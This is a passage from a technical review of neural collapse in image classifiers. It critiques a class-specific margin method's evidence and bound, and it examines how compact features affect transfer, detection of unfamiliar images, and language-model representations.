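| ImageNet, MAE ViT-B | 80.4 → 82.0 | 94.5 → 94.8 | 62.7 → 66.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 from scratch | 70.9 → 73.9 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 56.7 → 61.9 |

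They ran every experiment three times, and the standard deviations are at most about 0.4 points, so most of these gains are probably not due to chance. MR² also beat 13 other methods on CIFAR-100 and with the CLIP ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best of those 13 raised accuracy on hard classes by about 1 point on each dataset. MR² still helped with stronger data augmentation, raising the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 78.1% when AutoAugment was used.

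Accuracy rises by more points in the hard classes, partly because they have more errors to correct. In the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, MR² removed 7% of the errors in hard classes and 12% of those in easy ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups narrowed only from 35.9 to 34.0 points. On CIFAR-100, MR² removed a larger share of the errors in hard classes (12%) than in easy ones (9%).

The ResNet-50 baseline is also weak. Cui and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, also trained for 300 epochs, reached 77.8% overall and 59.4% on hard classes, both higher than MR² achieved from scratch. Other training choices can evidently matter more than MR², and its gain might be smaller with a stronger training recipe.

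### Is the tolerance evidence against full compactness?

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of MR² separately on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-32.

| Training loss | All classes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 70.9 | 84.5 | 56.7 |
| Same target margin for every class | 70.6 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| Class-specific target margins | 72.8 | 85.1 | 60.4 |
| Cross-entropy plus pull without tolerance | 71.6 | 85.0 | 57.6 |
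| Cross-entropy plus pull with tolerance | 72.3 | 85.4 | 58.8 |
| Class-specific margins plus pull with tolerance | 73.9 | 85.9 | 61.9 |

The pull with tolerance adds 1.4 points over ordinary cross-entropy, and the pull without it adds 0.7. Pushing towards full compactness therefore did no harm overall, and the experiment suggests at most that a gentler push works better. It does not show that forcing every class to a point destroys useful spread.

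With one partner image and s̄ fixed at 1, the pull on a pair that has almost merged is also about four times as strong without the tolerance as with it. Zhu and colleagues don't report retuning the constant in front of the loss for the version without tolerance, and a smaller constant might have closed the gap. They also don't report how compact the features became in either case. A case against full compactness would require showing that accuracy falls as the spread approaches zero, over a range of strengths.

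Other evidence links compactness to better accuracy. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* argues that cross-entropy training behaves approximately like a support vector machine (a classifier that maximises margins), so the margins between classes keep growing during the terminal phase. Its margin bound accounts for the rise in test accuracy over the same period. However, the paper also finds that networks with 100% training accuracy can perform very differently on test images depending on which class occupies which corner of the simplex frame.

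### Does the bound measure spread?

On their conference poster, Zhu and colleagues call a_k "feature variability", but it is the average squared length of the feature vectors. The bound would be the same for any two classes with equal average squared length, however differently their features scatter. A fully collapsed class whose mean has length 2 has a_k = 4, while a class with mean length 1 and spread 1 has a_k = 2, so the rule gives the collapsed class a 26% larger target.

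At the spread ratio of about 0.33 that Zhu and colleagues quote for ImageNet, spread supplies only about a tenth of a_k, so eliminating it would lower the complexity term by 5%. The share could be larger in other networks. At the ratio of about 1.2 estimated earlier for Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, spread would supply 58% of a_k.

Differences in spread also have little effect on the targets. For two classes with mean length 1 and spread ratios of 0.2 and 0.5, the values of a are 1.04 and 1.25, and their cube roots are only 6% apart. Using these targets instead of equal ones lowers the complexity term for the pair by 0.14%. The targets would differ greatly only if the classes differed more in spread or in the lengths of their means.

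Those lengths, like the spread ratio, depend on the choice of origin. In the made-up example from the section on measures, the overall mean contributes 100 to a, the centred class mean 4 and the spread 9. Subtracting the overall mean from every feature vector reduces a from 113 to 13 and raises the spread's share from 8% to 69%, without changing how the features scatter.

The rule fails for CLIP networks because they rescale every feature vector to length 1, which makes a_k equal to 1 for every class and all the targets equal. Zhu and colleagues therefore extend the bound to other p-norms and use p = 3 for CLIP. To compute a vector's p-norm, take the absolute value of each entry, raise it to the power p, sum the results and take the p-th root. Ordinary length is the case p = 2.

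For vectors of Euclidean length 1, the 3-norm measures how concentrated a vector is in a few coordinates. It is 1 for a vector with a single non-zero entry and 0.31 for a vector with 1,024 equal entries. A class that had collapsed to a point could have either value, so the CLIP targets needn't reflect spread. Hard classes on ImageNet still gained between 1.8 and 3.0 points with each of the five norms that Zhu and colleagues tried, from p = 1 to p = 9. If different ways of setting the targets all help, the theory of spread probably doesn't explain why they work. CLIP with equal targets would be an obvious control, but Zhu and colleagues report the equal-target test only for CIFAR-100.

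The cube root also depends on how the bound is assembled. Zhu and colleagues give a separate limit for each class, with a complexity term proportional to √a_k/γ_k. Minimising the average of these terms, by the same calculation Cao and colleagues used to get their exponent, would make the targets proportional to the fourth root of a_k. Making the terms equal across classes would require the square root. The cube-root rule reduces the imbalance between classes but does not remove it. With a = 1 and a = 8, the larger term is 2.8 times the smaller under equal targets and 1.4 times under the cube-root rule.

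### Is the bound numerically informative?

A bound on an error rate is informative only if it is below 1. On ImageNet, the factor in front of the square root is 5.0Λ. If every class has the same typical feature length ℓ and target γ, the complexity term is 158Λℓ/γ, which is below 1 only if γ is larger than 158Λℓ.

The classifier can't come near such targets. Two weight vectors of length at most Λ can differ by at most 2Λ, so the score gap on a feature vector of length ℓ is at most 2Λℓ, which is 1.3% of the target. The training loss would then stay close to ln 1,000, the loss for guessing at random, and the first term of the bound would be almost 10. Smaller targets reduce the loss, but they raise the complexity term by far more. The same comparison works for unequal targets and feature lengths, and the bound on ImageNet cannot fall below log₂ 1,000, about 9.97.

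The step from margin loss to cross-entropy is part of the problem, because the margin loss never exceeds 1. Without that step, the bound could fall below 1 only with more than 8C³ training images. This threshold is eight billion images for 1,000 classes and eight million for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Cortes and colleagues warn that their version may give weak guarantees when there are many classes.

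The bound also makes two assumptions that do not generally hold for MR². First, it treats the features as fixed, although the network normally learns them from the same images. The experiment with frozen MoCo v2 features fits this assumption best, but its overall gain of 1.3 points was the smallest in the table of results. Second, the bound requires targets chosen in advance, while MR² computes them from the training data. Zhu and colleagues expect this to add only a "modest overhead", but the corresponding theorem by Cortes and colleagues multiplies the complexity term by the number of classes and adds a further term for each class. On ImageNet, these added terms alone come to 0.74 if every target is half its permitted maximum.

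A bound far above 1 can still be useful if it rises and falls with the true error. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether theirs does. They could have calculated the complexity term for many networks, or for each class, and compared it with the error on new images.

### What else could explain the gains

The ablation shows that differences between the targets matter. Equal targets left accuracy at 70.6%, while class-specific ones raised it to 72.8%. Targets only a few percent apart probably wouldn't have such an effect, so either the targets differed much more than typical spread ratios would imply, or something else about the method helped. Zhu and colleagues don't report the target for each class.

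The method may change which images the network learns most from. In the two-class example, doubling the target halves the gradient on the score gap when the two scores are equal, but nearly doubles it when the correct class is already ahead by 3. For classes with large targets, the network thus learns less from doubtful images and more from those it already classifies correctly. This could help with mislabelled or ambiguous photographs, whatever the spread of the class.

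The targets may also fluctuate. The running averages keep 90% of their value at each update, so only 12% of the original value remains after 20 updates. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 images contains one or two images per class, so the targets would be noisy if each update uses a single batch. This noise might itself reduce overfitting.

MR² also raised the smallest angle between any two weight vectors from 58.4 to 81.8 degrees, much closer to the angle in a simplex frame. The average gap between the probability of the correct class and that of its closest rival rose from 0.158 to 0.373. Better separation between similar classes could account for some of the extra accuracy. Zhu and colleagues state that the method narrows the difference in probability gap between easy and hard classes, but in their figures that difference was 0.143 before and 0.146 after. Only the ratio of the two groups' gaps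 shrank, from 2.5 to 1.5.

Three more training runs could separate these explanations. One could set the targets from spread alone, and another from mean length alone. A third could shuffle the targets among the classes, which would keep their range and noise but break their link with the features. If the shuffled targets worked as well as the originals, the gain would not depend on which classes are spread out.

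## What the remaining variation contains and whether it is useful

MR² pulls widely spread classes together, which helps on the classes a network already knows. But ImageNet networks have other uses too. In transfer learning, practitioners adapt a network trained on one dataset to a new task, often by keeping its features fixed and training a new classifier on them. The success of this method suggests an argument that ImageNet features cannot have collapsed:

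1. Fully collapsed features preserve only the class label.
2. Features that serve new tasks must preserve more than that.
3. ImageNet features serve new tasks.
4. Therefore, ImageNet features have not fully collapsed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but its relevance to NC1 depends on how much three differences matter. NC1 describes the last-layer features of training images as training continues indefinitely, whereas transfer learning involves new images, sometimes relies on earlier layers, and starts from a network trained for a finite time.

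### A ceiling for merged classes

Hui and colleagues illustrate the first premise with CIFAR-10. Suppose a network learns only two groups of five classes each and maps every image to one of two points. A new classifier on these fixed features must give all images at a point the same label, so it can get at most one class right per point, or two of the ten classes, for 20% accuracy. With m points and C equally common classes, the maximum accuracy is m/C.

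The ceiling requires collapse on new images, which Hui and colleagues found in none of their networks, so it describes a limiting case.

Hui and colleagues also trained networks on merged classes. One network learned to tell odd digits from even ones on 1,000 MNIST images. A ResNet-18 learned to tell vehicles from animals, with four kinds of each, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They saved copies of each network at different points in training and measured the plain variance ratio on the training images. They then trained each copy further on the finer classes, using 500 other images for the ten digits and 10,000 for the eight kinds of vehicle and animal. Copies that had collapsed more had lower test accuracy on the finer classes.

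This experiment doesn't test the ceiling, because Hui and colleagues retrained all the layers, not just the classifier. It also can't separate collapse from other effects of long training, since the more collapsed copies had usually trained longer on the broad groups. A poor learning rate probably doesn't explain the results, because they tried a wide range of rates for each copy and reported the best result.

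They left out results with fixed features because accuracy was much worse. The lower accuracy would make sense if earlier layers kept distinctions that the last layer had mostly lost. In a small MNIST network, they found that earlier layers collapsed later and less completely than the last layer.

### Finer classes inside collapsed ones

A small amount of variation can preserve far more information than the ceiling suggests. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it showed the usual signs of collapse, then tried to recover the original ten classes from its features.

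For each merged class, Yang and colleagues reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that mainly preserves which points are neighbours, and split them into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier on the full features, using the clusters as labels. Its test accuracy on the ten original classes was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the features of new images had fully collapsed, its accuracy could not have exceeded 50%. Yang and colleagues used no information about the original classes except their number and, at the end, the best matching of clusters to class names.

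A linear classifier can use tiny differences by giving them large weights. Suppose the centred mean of a merged class has length 1. The means of its two original classes lie 0.01 to either side of it, and the features of each class have a standard deviation of 0.001 along the line between them. If there is no other variation, the plain variance ratio is about 0.0001. Yet the two original classes are 20 standard deviations apart, so they are as easy to separate as if every deviation were a hundred times larger.

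Further training need not remove this information, even if the spread keeps shrinking. In the model by Tirer and colleagues, passing through more layers multiplies all deviations along a given direction by the same factor. The gap between the two original classes therefore shrinks by the same factor as the scatter around each, and the classes stay 20 standard deviations apart until rounding errors interfere. So the first premise holds when the variation is exactly zero, but can fail badly when there is any variation at all. Yang and colleagues still found the finer structure after 1,000 epochs.

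Some distinctions within a merged class are lost. In networks trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes, the features of bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, as did those of crabs and lobsters. Buses and trains remained separate from bicycles. Classes stayed much more separate when the groups were chosen at random. ResNets and DenseNets preserved finer structure on the merged CIFAR-10 classes, but VGG networks didn't, and the strength of the effect varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

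Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can separate two clusters of artificial data that share a label. However, the theorem covers a limited number of training steps and requires far more input dimensions than the cube of the number of training examples, which means over a billion dimensions for 1,000 images.

*Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls this kind of test coarse-to-fine transfer. It studies supervised contrastive learning, which trains features directly by pulling images with the same label together and pushing others apart. To preserve subclasses, the paper adds a loss term that also distinguishes images within a class. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses a mixture of supervised contrastive learning and a version that ignores labels and pulls together only altered copies of the same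 image.

### Class separation and transfer from ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested how the compactness of classes affects transfer from ImageNet. They trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine losses and measured class separation on the training images. They divided the average cosine distance between images of the same class by the average over all pairs of images, then subtracted the result from 1, so full collapse gives a value of 1.

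If R² is the class separation and every feature vector has length 1, the plain variance ratio is (1 − R²)/R². The table includes this ratio, as well as accuracy on a dataset of car models both with fixed features and after retraining the whole network.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Plain variance ratio | Cars, fixed features | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
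| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 1.87 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| With label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 1.38 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| With extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7% | 0.572 | 0.75 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 0.56 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 0.18 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy with fixed features on eight new datasets was −0.93. The losses also differ in other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that compactness lowers accuracy on new datasets. A better test changes only the temperature in cosine softmax, which calculates scores from the cosines between features and weight vectors. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%.

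The harm was mostly confined to the last layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar features through about the first two-thirds of their layers. After retraining on the new tasks, cross-entropy networks averaged 86.2% and squared-error networks 85.6%. A network with a fully collapsed last layer could still adapt well, so good results after retraining are poor evidence about the last layer.

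The second premise also doesn't hold for every new task. A dataset of cat and dog breeds shares 25 of its 37 breeds with ImageNet, and Kornblith and colleagues reached 71.2% on it just by translating the network's ImageNet predictions into breed names, which fully collapsed features could support. They also retrained the 1,000-class ImageNet classifier on 40,000 images that the network hadn't trained on. Features with more class separation did better there, because the new task had exactly the same classes as the old one.

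The third premise holds for last-layer features, which reach 94% accuracy on a dataset of flowers without retraining the network. But this shows only that the features of flower photographs are informative. A network could map every ImageNet training image to its class mean and still map new flower photographs to many different points between those means. Transfer therefore shows that new images do not all collapse exactly to the class means, but it does not rule out NC1. Direct measurements of training features are better evidence about NC1.

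Of the nine losses Kornblith and colleagues tested, even the one that produced the most compact classes left a plain variance ratio of 0.18 on training images. With ordinary cross-entropy, class separation peaked early in training and then fell, so the spread within classes was growing relative to the distances between them. However, they chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images, so the networks may not have reached the terminal phase.

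Some of the useful variation may lie in directions that the original classifier doesn't use but a new classifier can. In Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, the scatter in those directions kept growing.

### Transfer and the detection of unfamiliar images

Compact classes may help a network recognise that an image belongs to none of them, because tight clusters leave empty space where unfamiliar images can land. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to get both this benefit and good transfer learning from one network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They kept features spread out in the encoder, the main part of the network, by rewarding a large distance between each image's features and those of its nearest neighbour. To encourage collapse after the encoder, they added a projector made of two layers with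 fixed simplex-frame weights.

In the table, transfer error is the error of a small new classifier trained on fixed features, averaged over eight datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network classifies as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Network and features | Covariance ratio | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
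| VGG, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small transformer, ordinary | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Small transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| Small transformer, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Within each modified network, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, better at detecting unfamiliar images and worse at transfer. Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection and weakens transfer. Comparisons between networks fit this conclusion less well. The ordinary VGG was much more collapsed than the modified VGG's encoder but worse at detection. The modified transformer's encoder had more than twice the covariance ratio of the ordinary transformer but almost the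 same transfer error.

Other changes could explain part of the gain. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that normalises each image separately. In the VGG network, this replacement raised the covariance ratio from 1.40 to 2.18 and cut transfer error by 10.1 points, a larger reduction than the whole method achieved over the ordinary network. New datasets have different batch statistics, so the replacement might help for reasons unrelated to spread.

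### New classes from a few examples

Galanti and colleagues (2021) argue that collapse helps a network learn new classes from a few examples. If a class has spread s, a mean calculated from n examples typically differs from the true mean by s/√n. Halving the spread therefore reduces this error as much as using four times as many examples.

For a nearest-class-mean classifier given n examples of each of k new classes, their bound on the error becomes 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n), where V is the class-distance normalised variance of the new classes. With five classes and five examples of each, the bound is about 77V, so it is informative only if V is below 0.013.

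To explain why V should be small for classes the network has never learned, Galanti and colleagues treat the original and new classes as random draws from the same pool. On average, V for new classes can then exceed V for the original ones only by terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of original classes. The proof also requires that no two class means are too close. In their 2022 paper, they concede that such assumptions may be hard to justify in practice and instead bound the error on new classes directly, but they call the new bounds "typically loose".

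In the 2021 experiments, V on new classes fell during training, but on three of the four datasets it stayed well above V on the original classes. Networks trained on more original classes showed less collapse on those classes but transferred better, with more compact features for new classes and higher accuracy from five examples.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Kornblith and colleagues, because the compactness that helps is that of the new classes. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) likewise finds that accuracy is higher when a network's features collapse more on the new task's training data. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) weakens the requirement further, requiring low variation only along the directions that matter for the decision.

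| New task | Effect of compact original classes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The original classes again | Helps | Kornblith and colleagues |
| New classes from the same pool | Helps only if the new classes are compact too | Galanti and colleagues |
| Finer classes within the original ones | Makes them impossible to separate at exactly zero variation, but small variation can be enough | Hui and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
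| Different distinctions, such as car models | Hurts fixed features, with little effect after retraining | Kornblith and colleagues |

Stopping training before collapse may bring only a small benefit. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) trains an extra transformation on top of fixed features and stops before the classes collapse. This raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on average compared with training the transformation to the end.

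### Language models as a comparison

A language model is also a classifier, whose input is the preceding text and whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modeling breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. There are far more classes than feature dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training stops early, and the same text can continue in different ways. In their dataset of children's stories, over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The single feature vector for that opening can't equal the class means of all the tokens that follow it, just as the feature vector for a picture that appears under two labels can't equal both class means.

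Wu and Papyan trained language models with up to 205 million parameters on these stories. Larger models and longer training produced less within-class variability, and models with less variability tended to predict unseen text better. The link between collapse and better predictions persisted among models that differed only in random seed.

Their evidence that variability falls with size is weaker than it looks, because they divided V by an additional squared distance between class means. Doubling every feature leaves V unchanged but cuts this modified measure to a quarter. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the modified measure produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the paper. Using V itself, Abrahao found no consistent trend with size across 14 published models.

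In 13 of these models, 79% to 91% of the variance in features near the output was between different contexts with the same next token. This puts the ratio of within-class to between-class variance between roughly 4 and 10, with common tokens weighted more heavily. In the Pythia models, this share dipped early in training and then grew again while predictions kept improving. Abrahao concludes that the variation is stored information about the context, not unfinished collapse.

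### The information floor

Abrahao supports this interpretation with a lower bound on spread. Take two tokens, "he" and "she", and all the contexts in which one of them comes next. Let u be the difference between their weight vectors, with length at most R. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model assigns "he" the probability q(h) = σ(u · h), up to a constant, where σ is the logistic function. Let q̄ be the average of q, and let I be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, which measures how much the context tells the model about the choice. If D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean over all these contexts, then

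D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

The proof has three steps:

1. I is at most Var(q)/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so the context can be informative only if the probability varies.
2. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so Var(q) is at most Var(u · h)/16.
3. The variance of u · h is at most R²D.

For example, suppose half the contexts give "he" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Then I is 0.368 nats, and with R = 1 the spread D must be at least 1.47. The true minimum is higher, because the difference between the two scores must be 2.20 in one half and −2.20 in the other, which gives a variance of 4.83. Abrahao tested the inequality from the first two steps on 286 pairs of tokens and found that it held for all of them, with a median variance 21 times the lower bound.

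The floor applies to the two tokens together, not to each one separately. If the context always determined which token came next, the features for "he" could all be at one point and those for "she" at another. Both tokens would then have collapsed, and the distance between the points would provide the required spread. Spread within a single token comes from ambiguous contexts. In the example, if the probabilities are accurate, a tenth of the contexts followed by "he" belong to the half that favours "she", so the features of "he" have a variance of at least 1.74.

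Abrahao's measurements also support the stored-information interpretation for only part of the variance. Among groups of similar tokens, the distances between token means were larger where the context was more informative about the choice among them, with a partial correlation of 0.755. The information measured in one model also predicted these distances in other models. But these distances account for only 4% to 13% of the total variance in most models. The much larger variation between contexts of the same token showed no such relation, so whether it is stored context remains untested.

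The floor applies only partly to images. If whippets and greyhounds are separate classes, the floor requires their features to differ, which a simplex frame already ensures. The last two steps of the proof also apply within one class. Let D be the spread of whippet photographs and q the probability, for each photograph, of "whippet" rather than "greyhound". Then D is at least 16 Var(q)/R². If q is 0.95 for half the photographs and 0.65 for the rest, D is at least 0.36/R².

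However, training pushes q towards 1 on every whippet photograph. If the network can fit them all, Var(q) and the floor both go to zero. Some spread remains necessary if nearly identical pictures have different labels, as can happen when a crop removes the dog. The floor also falls as the weights grow, and it applies to absolute spread, not spread relative to the distances between classes.

An ImageNet classifier has no output for most of what a new task might need, such as a dog's posture or the colour of a car. The floor on within-class variation does not require the network to keep that information. A language model's loss rewards features that reflect the context, because the context changes the right prediction, but useful within-class variation in an image classifier may just be left over from earlier layers.

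### What a theory of representation learning has to add

A theory that reduces each class to a point cannot say which new tasks its features will serve. A more useful theory would describe the arrangement inside each class. The split of the total covariance into within-class and between-class parts works again one level down:

Σ_W = Σ_sub + Σ_rest.

Here Σ_sub is the scatter of subclass means around their class mean, and Σ_rest is the scatter of images around their own subclass mean. Under NC1, Σ_sub + Σ_rest vanishes. A new classifier's ability to recover the subclasses depends on the size of Σ_sub relative to Σ_rest along the directions that separate the subclasses, and NC1 does not determine this relative size.

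The theory has to include the images to predict that ratio. The unconstrained features model uses only the labels, so it makes the same prediction for a class that merges crabs with lobsters as for one that merges airplanes with dogs. The theory would also have to predict where a network places images from classes it wasn't trained on, since good transfer may depend more on that than on the spread of the original classes.

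Researchers could test such a theory by giving all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds a single label, training well into the terminal phase, and tracking both parts of the scatter on training and new photographs. If the two parts shrink in proportion, the breeds will remain recoverable however compact the merged class becomes. If Σ_sub shrinks faster than the other part, on new photographs as well as training ones, the accuracy of a classifier trained to identify breeds from the fixed features should fall towards 1 in 120, the highest accuracy possible if every photograph had the same features.
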